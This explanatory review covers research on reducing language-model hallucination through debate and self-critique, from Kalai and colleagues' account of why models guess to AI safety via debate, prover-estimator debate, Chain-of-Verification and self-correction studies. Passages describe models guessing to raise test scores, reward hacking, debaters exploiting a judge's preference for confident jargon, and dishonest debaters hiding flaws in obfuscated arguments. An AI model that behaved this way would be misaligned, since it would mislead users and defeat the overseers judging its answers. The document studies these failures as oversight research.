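# Reducing hallucination through debate and self-critique without large human-labelled datasets

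## What is a hallucination, and what could debate or self-critique do about it?

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the documents given to the model. Models write such statements as fluently as correct ones, so a reader usually has to look the matter up to find the error. Debate and self-critique are two families of methods for reducing hallucination. In self-critique, a model examines its own answer and revises it. In debate, several models, often copies of the same one, challenge each other's answers. The challenge can correct the answer immediately, help a judge decide whether to believe it, or provide a reward from which the model learns. These methods are appealing partly because the obvious alternative is to pay people to check a very large number of answers.

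### Errors about the world and errors about a document

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These are errors about the world, and they could not be detected from the question alone.

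Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a referral letter that names a drug but not its dose, and the model writes that the patient takes 20 milligrams a day. That is a hallucination too, even if the patient does take 20 milligrams, because the letter does not support it. A summary can also match the letter and still be wrong, if the letter gives the wrong date of birth. Comparing the summary with the letter would catch the invented dose, but catching the wrong birth date requires an outside record.

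Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or external reality. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts logical contradictions. The breadth of the definition affects what a reduction in hallucination means. If logical contradictions count, a method that corrects only those has reduced hallucination, even if factual errors such as wrong dates remain.

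### Why models guess

A language model first learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if those documents contained none.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the task is to sort them. Any pretrained model can sit this test. Let |E| be the number of plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of falsehoods in what the model writes then obeys

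error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in the training text. For birthdays both subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. What remains is the link between the two abilities. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

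How often a pretrained model hallucinates depends on how rare the facts are. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. Many birthdays appearing only once implies that many more never appear at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that recur in the training text, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic.

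Other errors occur when a model has all the information it needs for a task but is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Self-critique can catch a miscounted letter, because the model can spell the word again, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. A critic with the same training has the same gap, so at best it can recognise the answer as a guess.

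That would still be worth having, since a model can always say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise declines, never hallucinates. Their lower bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then refine those models, partly to make them more truthful, so one might expect the guessing to stop.

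Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits its ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than a flawed answer containing a hallucination would earn. They recommend scoring rules that deduct points for wrong answers. Their argument proves that guessing raises the expected score under this grading, but not how much of any particular model's guessing the grading has caused.

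### How common hallucination is in late 2026

A useful current benchmark is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models independently of the companies that build them. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each model answers 3,000 open questions once, without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

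In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the "hallucination rate" of GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, and that of its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. It is easy to read this as saying that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The definition is quite different:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

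The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. A model that knows almost everything can therefore have a very high rate if it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

The same test yields a net score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. We can use it to calculate the share of all questions that a model got wrong. The table shows this share for two Claude models from Anthropic and two Gemini models from Google, using the current results and those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "About" marks a calculated figure.

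| Model and reasoning effort | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Models that know more are not necessarily better at holding back when they don't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. More thinking time does not always lower the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, though that is one model on one test.

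These figures do not measure how often an ordinary conversation will contain a falsehood, because the questions are hard by design and the models cannot search. Artificial Analysis (2026) made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that models had largely mastered, so scores from the earlier version are not comparable. The test covers only errors about the world. For errors about documents, Artificial Analysis runs a separate benchmark of legal work, which compares every memo or summary with the case files and gives no credit to one containing a material hallucination.

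### How models learn from human labels

Two techniques account for most of the training that follows pretraining and imitation of good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In preference training, people or models compare answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the model being trained learns to write answers more like the preferred ones.

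The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines the two. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes its three stages. The model first learns to imitate high-quality example answers. Human comparisons then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model using those predictions as the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, so that it doesn't learn to produce gibberish that scores well. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the human comparisons.

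None of this guarantees truth, because raters record which answer they prefer, not whether it is accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns the same preference. Someone comparing two biographies can say in a minute which reads better. To label them for accuracy, the same person would have to look up every claim in each, and in medicine or law might need professional training to understand the sources. The labels also go out of date quickly, because a new version of the model makes new mistakes that they don't cover.

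One response is to let a model do the labelling. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgments replace or supplement human ones. Srivastava and Aggarwal say that RLAIF makes annotation much cheaper while performing comparably. They treat Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs according to written principles, as a special case that works particularly well for harmlessness. Accuracy is a different target, though, because a model can often tell whether a reply is rude from the reply alone, but it can't check a date without knowing the correct one.

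When a computer can check the result, developers can reward code that passes its tests or a sum that is correct, without relying on opinions, but there is no such test for biographies. Whatever the source of the reward, the model may learn reward hacking, which means raising its score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better.

The condition "without large human-labelled datasets" rules out paying people to mark many thousands of model answers as true or false. It still allows the use of encyclopedias, supplied documents and program tests, which took a lot of human work but were not made to grade this model. It also allows people to check a small sample of answers by hand, say a few hundred, to find out whether the method worked.

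### A biography with a wrong date

Suppose a model writes, "The mathematician Emmy Noether was born in Erlangen in 1882, proved her famous theorem in Göttingen, and emigrated to the United States in 1923." The last date is ten years too early. Debate or self-critique can involve four roles.

- The **generator** is the model that wrote the sentence.
- The **critic** looks for errors in it. A good critic might object that Noether left only after the Nazi government had driven her from her post in Göttingen, which puts the move in 1933.
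- The **judge**, a person or another model, reads the sentence and the objection and decides which to believe.
- The **validator** is a check that rests on something outside the models, here an encyclopedia entry on Noether.

The critic may also be wrong. If it disputes the correct birth year confidently enough, the generator may replace that year with a wrong one. A judge without a validator can only judge by how plausible the two accounts are.

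Methods differ in how they fill these roles. In self-critique, one model is both generator and critic. It rereads its sentence about Noether and either changes the date or leaves it. Some versions use a blind check, in which the model answers the question "When did Noether emigrate?" without seeing the biography, so that the earlier text cannot influence the answer. In peer debate, three models might each write a biography, two with 1933 and one with 1923, then read one another's versions, revise, and settle the date by a vote. In judged debate, one model defends 1923, another attacks it, and a judge who took no part in the writing decides between them.

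Any of these can run at inference, while the model is answering a user. The user then gets the corrected date, but the answer takes more computation, and the model itself is unchanged and may write 1923 again next time. The exchange can also take place in training. The verdicts on thousands of such biographies become rewards or preference pairs, and the model should then make fewer errors even with no critic present. This is a form of RLAIF when the judge is a model. It carries an added risk because a judge that favours confident prose will teach the generator to write it, whereas the same judge at inference would only spoil some answers.

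### The claim that debate exposes hidden flaws

Srivastava and Aggarwal make a strong claim for these methods. They argue that adversarial settings expose flaws that would otherwise stay hidden, and so reduce hallucination without large labelled datasets.

Their survey groups debate and self-play with techniques for improving reasoning, such as rewards from compilers and unit tests, and separates them from techniques for satisfying human preferences. It connects reasoning to facts through a general remark that stronger reasoning can improve factual reliability and reduce hallucination. The survey gives no count of false claims with that remark, and its claim can be no stronger than the experiments behind it. The remark is plausible for counting letters in DEEPSEEK, but much less so for recalling Adam Kalai's birthday.

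For the claim to hold, the critic must object to 1923 and leave 1882 alone. The judge, or the generator on rereading, must accept the good objection and reject the bad ones. The replacement must be the true date or an admission of ignorance, not another guess. Even then, false statements could drop because the model has stopped mentioning dates, which would make the biography more accurate but less informative.

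## Why would an opponent expose errors that a single checker misses?

A model asked whether a biography of Emmy Noether is accurate may simply answer yes, since it receives no penalty if the emigration date is wrong by ten years. If training rewards a second model only when it exposes an error in the biography, that model gets nothing for approving everything, so it learns to look for the weakest claim. The generator, in turn, learns that weak claims lower its score.

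### A game that rewards refutation

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes this kind of contest. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. The debates are used for training, and afterwards the model can answer without an opponent. The paper also suggests saving human time by training a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts.

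The proposal rests on the hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both sides should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question for each setting. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that they mentioned that the game is zero-sum but did not formally analyse it.

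"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare all the beaches and climates. Following one line of argument is enough, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. For the same reason, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if several others stand.

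Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model supplies a solution x, the judge only has to check it, and can answer yes to question q whenever

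∃x: H(q, x) = 1

or in words, whenever some x passes the check. This gives the class NP. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for instance, but multiplying two proposed factors is easy.

A single model is less useful when the claim is that something does not exist, such as a better move in a game. An opponent can produce the better move if there is one. The condition becomes

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

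so the first model wins only with an x that survives every possible reply y. Allowing a polynomial number of further replies gives PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and also perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

Counting primes shows how the opponent saves the judge work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob, the opponent, points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

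In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge inspects only that step. For a circuit of m logic gates, the judge has to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

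These results are about computation, not factual accuracy, and they assume debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity arguments only as analogies.

### One false claim among twenty

A biography is not a computation, but one bad claim can spoil it in much the same way. Let R(c) be 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. The answer is fully correct exactly when

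min R(c) = 1

where the minimum runs over all the claims in the answer. The least reliable claim decides the result. Anyone who can point to it has no need to check the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, build a training method on this, in which a critic learns to search for the minimum and the generator learns to raise it, while a validator checks only the claim that the critic picks.

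Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them false. Looking up one claim at random finds the error 5% of the time, while looking up all 20 always finds it. If a critic can pick out the false claim 60% of the time, one lookup finds the error at that rate, whereas random checking would need 12 lookups to match it.

The critic makes an even bigger difference to the training signal. If the generator earns a point whenever the lookup finds nothing wrong, an answer with one false claim earns an average of 0.95 points under random checking and 0.40 with this critic. A fully correct answer earns one point either way, so removing the error gains the generator 0.60 points with the critic, compared with 0.05 under random checking.

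The 60% is invented for the example, and the benefit depends on it. A critic that picks claims at random is no better than random checking, and one that always disputes the birth year when the emigration date is wrong is worse. Any critic that sometimes misses the false claim will also make answers look better than they are, which is why the answer above earns 0.40 even though it contains an error.

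The lookup also protects true claims. If the critic disputes a correct birth year for Noether, the encyclopedia confirms it and the generator loses nothing. Without a validator, a persuasive critic could be rewarded for disputing true claims.

Rewarding only flawless answers also favours short ones. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is entirely correct about 36% of the time, and an answer with five claims about 77% of the time. An answer with no claims is never wrong. The minimum ignores coverage, and it treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten.

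### When a higher score means a more accurate answer

In judged debate there may be no lookup, in which case the judge's opinion is the whole reward. Srivastava and Aggarwal give a condition for such training to converge on the truth:

∇θ E[J(πθ, π_adv)] · v_truth > 0

Here θ stands for the weights of the model in training, J for the judge's score when that model debates an adversary, and v_truth for a change in the weights that would make the model more accurate. ∇θ marks the direction in which the average score rises fastest, which is the direction training follows. The inequality requires this direction to point at least partly the same way as v_truth, so that a change that raises the judge's score also raises accuracy on average.

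Training through debate can reward hallucination. Suppose the generator would win two more debates in every hundred by leaving out dates it is unsure of, but ten more by adding an invented day and month to them. Training will favour the invented details, and the zero-sum rule doesn't prevent this unless the critic can convince the judge that they are invented.

The condition can also hold early in training and fail later. Early debaters make crude errors that any judge can recognise once someone points them out. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that as debaters improve, they push the debate into complex cases where the judge is least reliable. The debaters may then settle into exploiting the judge's habits, such as a tendency to favour confident jargon. Srivastava and Aggarwal predict this from theory and do not measure how often it happens.

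Irving and colleagues worried that training could go in cycles. Two models could learn to be honest, then lose the skill of refuting lies because they no longer encounter any, which would let one of them return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this, but isn't guaranteed to.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that an honest debater can find a flaw whenever one exists. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption often failed when people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could locate the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

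Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Splitting the ranges further only hides the flaw among more claims. They doubt that this trick would succeed, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They saw no such giveaway in the physics arguments.

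In the 20-claim example, obfuscation would leave the critic certain that the answer is wrong but able to pick out the false claim only 5% of the time. To the judge, this would look similar to a debate in which an honest debater makes a long, correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step that anyone checks is right, and the opponent insists that there must be an error somewhere.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the entire argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes this approach, which lets an honest side with limited computing power win. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when a model's own reasoning is short, a version that a human can judge may be too long for the model to produce.

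Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task instead. A model called the prover breaks its answer into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to identify the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim up further. It gains points only if it gets the direction right, and in proportion to the estimator's error. In the last round, human judgement decides the outcome.

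In the earlier example of 20 subclaims, one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 95% chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only five percentage points, so the prover gains very little. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to at most a quarter of a percentage point. The estimator defeats the argument by assigning probabilities that reflect suitable doubt, without finding the flaw.

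The same doubt can also defeat a correct argument. An honest prover needs a stable set of subclaims to win. The set is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some small ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

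The conclusion "All 20 claims in this biography are true" is much more fragile, because one error anywhere overturns it. This makes ρ equal to 20, the highest value possible with 20 subclaims. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. If the opponent picked subclaims at random, it would grow as the number of subclaims to that same power. For the biography, ρ and the number of subclaims are both 20, so the new protocol has no advantage on this measure.

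The protocol's guarantee also applies on average over many questions, not to every verdict. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem behind this guarantee. The error came from the original definition of stability.

It is also unclear whether models can learn to play this game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages, which test reading comprehension rather than recall. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, and do not think the failure refutes the theory. They say that scale alone does not explain it, but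 they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

### Errors that generator and critic share

An obfuscated argument is a problem for a critic that has detected a wrong answer, but critics often fail to detect factual errors at all. If the generator learned from its training text that Noether emigrated in 1923, a critic that started as a copy of it has probably learned the same error and won't challenge the date. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that debating models can drift into a "consensus hallucination", an error they all agree on.

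Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to give both the same weights, but then they also have the same gaps in knowledge. Wu and colleagues also start their generator and critic from the same base model, but they train the two jointly as opponents and rely on an outside validator.

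A critic's average detection rate can hide how poorly it detects some kinds of error. Suppose half of a generator's errors are slips that it would correct on a second attempt, and half are things it has learned wrongly. A critic that catches every slip but only 20% of the other errors catches 60% of errors overall. Once training has eliminated the slips, the same critic catches only 20% of the errors that remain.

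Still, a critic can flag a date as suspect without being able to supply the right one. It might learn that models often get emigration dates wrong, and challenge the claim for that reason. If there is an encyclopedia to consult, flagging the wrong date is enough, because the right one can be looked up. Otherwise the critic has no evidence to show the judge.

### Recalled facts and reasoned claims

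When a proof contains a mistake, some line does not follow from the lines before it, and the judge can check that step. The method in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper works because every step has inputs the judge can compare it with. A recalled fact such as "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" has no such inputs, so refuting it takes knowledge or a lookup.

Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it, because they need some evidence that can't be a lie. In the paper's one experiment, debaters raised a weak image classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% by revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit, but the rules prevented them from lying about pixels.

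Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. They describe debate as a way to verify step-by-step reasoning. A reply in the discussion below their post concedes that debate probably works poorly for knowledge gained from patterns. Srivastava and Aggarwal likewise think the assumption that checking is easier than generating is most defensible in mathematics, formal reasoning and code.

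Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debaters must be better than the judge, but what "better" means depends on the task. It might mean knowing more or reasoning better. A debater that reasons better can take the judge through the steps, but one that only remembers better can only assert that it is right unless it has a source to show.

A critic can sometimes expose a factual error by pointing to a related fact. If a biography says that Emmy Noether emigrated in 1923 after the Nazi government dismissed her, the critic can object that the Nazis came to power in 1933. A judge who knows that date can reject the claim without knowing anything about Noether. The critic can't challenge a wrong birthday this way if it isn't connected to other facts.

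Claims about a supplied document are easier to dispute than claims recalled from memory. If a summary of a referral letter gives a dose of 20 milligrams that isn't in the letter, the critic can ask the generator to quote the line, and the judge can see that there isn't one. We should therefore expect debate to help more with unfaithful summaries than with mistakes of recall.

Even without evidence, the critic can argue that the generator doesn't know the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and successfully argue that it is justified. This could lead the generator to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. But the objection "you have no source for that" applies equally to Noether's true birth year and the false date of her emigration. If the judge always accepts it, the biography will lose its correct dates along with the false ones.

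## Can a model correct its factual errors by criticising its own answer?

The easiest critic to set up is the model that wrote the answer, since self-critique takes another prompt but no training. This critic has the same gaps in knowledge as the generator, so it can fix a factual error only if the model would get that fact right under a different prompt, which some models do surprisingly often.

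### Draft, critique and revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) describe the basic loop in *Self-Refine*. The model writes a draft. In response to a second prompt, it gives feedback on the draft, pointing to particular phrases and suggesting how to improve them. In response to a third, it revises the draft, with the earlier drafts and feedback included in the prompt. The loop repeats until the model finds nothing left to change, up to a maximum of four rounds.

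The loop worked well on tasks where quality was a matter of taste or of meeting a list of requirements. In comparisons of GPT-4's dialogue replies, the refined version won 74.6% of the time. None of the seven tasks tested factual accuracy. The closest was school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the feedback, since ChatGPT responded to its own solutions with "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The models rarely detected their own wrong answers but could often revise them, and the gain exceeded five percentage points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong.

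A model would have the same difficulty correcting a biography that says Emmy Noether emigrated in 1923, because the sentence reads well and nothing in it prompts the model to recall the correct year, 1933. However, *Towards Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Self Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported more factual answers to medical questions from a loop that covers both gathering background knowledge and writing the answer.

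### Asking again without the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, changed what the critic looks at. They illustrate their four-step method with a request for a list of politicians born in New York City.

1. **Draft.** ChatGPT's list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
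3. **Answer.** The model answers each question in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the draft. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. **Rewrite.** The model sees the draft again, together with the questions and answers. It keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, even though it correctly answered "Chicago" when asked directly where she was born. Her name comes up easily in a list of New York politicians because she represented the state in the Senate. In tests with Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names in such lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. These percentages measure different things, since "Chicago" is a correct answer even though Clinton doesn't belong on the list. Still, the model clearly had knowledge that it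 didn't use when writing the lists.

In step 3, the model answers the checking questions without seeing its draft, because a language model continues whatever text is in its prompt. If the prompt lists Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by comparing four versions of the method. The joint version uses one prompt to produce both questions and answers with the draft in view. The two-step version answers all the questions together without the draft, and the separate version gives each question its own prompt. The final version adds an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft.

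| Version | Precision of lists | Correct / wrong names per list | Factual precision of biographies | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 / 2.95 | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.98 | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Separate | 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.79 | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

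Hiding the draft improved results on both tasks, although even the joint version beat the draft. The difference between 0.32 and 0.36 means little with only 56 list questions. The explicit comparison produced the largest improvement in the biographies, which suggests that a model can answer a checking question correctly and still fail to detect that the answer contradicts the draft.

The lists became more accurate partly by becoming shorter, losing over a third of their correct names along with most of the wrong ones. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 9.3 correct facts in the draft and 8.8 after the full procedure, while wrong facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

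The wording of the questions matters too. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the disputed claim in the prompt, and ChatGPT tended to agree with the suggested fact whether or not it was true. On a harder set of lists, yes/no questions gave a precision of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for open questions.

### Comparing repeated answers

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) look for guesses by asking a model the same question many times. They assume that the model will repeat facts it has learned, while invented facts will vary from answer to answer.

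The model writes its main answer and then 20 more answers to the same prompt, with more randomness in the choice of words. In one version of the method, a language model compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the new answers and says whether the new answer supports it. The score of sentence i is

S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) ÷ 20

where xₙ is 0 if answer n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear. A score near 1 suggests a hallucination. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are the sort of error this catches, because whichever date appeared in the main answer, the others would fail to support it.

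Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT separated the true sentences from the false ones better than the probabilities GPT-3 had given to its own words. Current leading models make far fewer errors, so a checker would have to find much rarer mistakes without flagging many true sentences. The method also detects errors without correcting them. A developer can use the score to delete a sentence or replace it with "I don't know", but if all 21 answers are guesses, none is a reliable correction.

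### Checking a summary against its sources

Self-critique is easier when the evidence is in the prompt. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) gave models a question and eight abstracts of academic papers, and asked for a summary with citations. The model then checked its summary one sentence at a time against the abstracts each sentence cited, wrote a critique of each sentence it judged unsupported, and used the critiques to revise the summary. Across 200 questions, the estimated number of hallucinations per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4, from 0.62 to 0.49 for ChatGPT and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2.

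These are estimates because the counts come from the same kind of automatic check that supplied the critiques. George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed whenever GPT-4 classified a claim as supported, but they agreed with only 66% of its objections, so they multiplied every count by two-thirds. This correction assumes that false objections make up the same share of the counts before and after revision. A model could also lower its count by deleting every sentence the checker flags, including the supported ones.

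The improvement seems to come from checking each sentence separately. When GPT-4 instead listed the false claims in the whole summary and then revised it, detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4's unadjusted figure as 1.26 rather than 1.55, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. On a separate benchmark of summaries, ChatGPT judged 71.2% correctly when each claim had its own prompt and 63.3% when a single prompt covered them all.

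### How the reference answer inflated early gains

Some early experiments reported large gains from self-correction on questions with a known answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to the use of the reference answer to decide when to stop. Revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference, so the model never had the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Real users can't apply this rule because they don't already have the correct answer.

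Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with this rule and without it. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Reference answer stops the loop | Model decides, one round | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, factual questions | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
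| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, factual questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The critique contributed very little to the rise from 75.8% to 89.7%. The common-sense questions are multiple choice with five options, so two different random guesses among the four options left after a wrong answer would fix half of the wrong answers and bring the score to 87.9%.

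When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without the reference answer, it abandoned a large share of its correct answers to the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to look for problems with its answer pushes it towards one of those options. The factual questions, from HotpotQA, are the most relevant to hallucination because the models had to answer from memory. There were only 100 of them, so GPT-3.5's drop in accuracy amounts to one question.

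A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look good. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing a long list of given words, and self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, the first answer alone scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct its own answers to general tasks. In their account, producing good feedback is the bottleneck, and self-correction works under any of these conditions:

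- Checking the answer is much easier than producing it, for instance because the answer splits into parts that the model can check one by one.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside the model, such as a program test or a search engine.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues place Chain-of-Verification under the first condition because each name on a list can be checked with one simple question. A biography can be split up in the same way, but answering "When did Emmy Noether emigrate?" is not much easier than writing the date in the first place. The model is trying to recall the date a second time, without seeing the draft, whose errors could mislead it.

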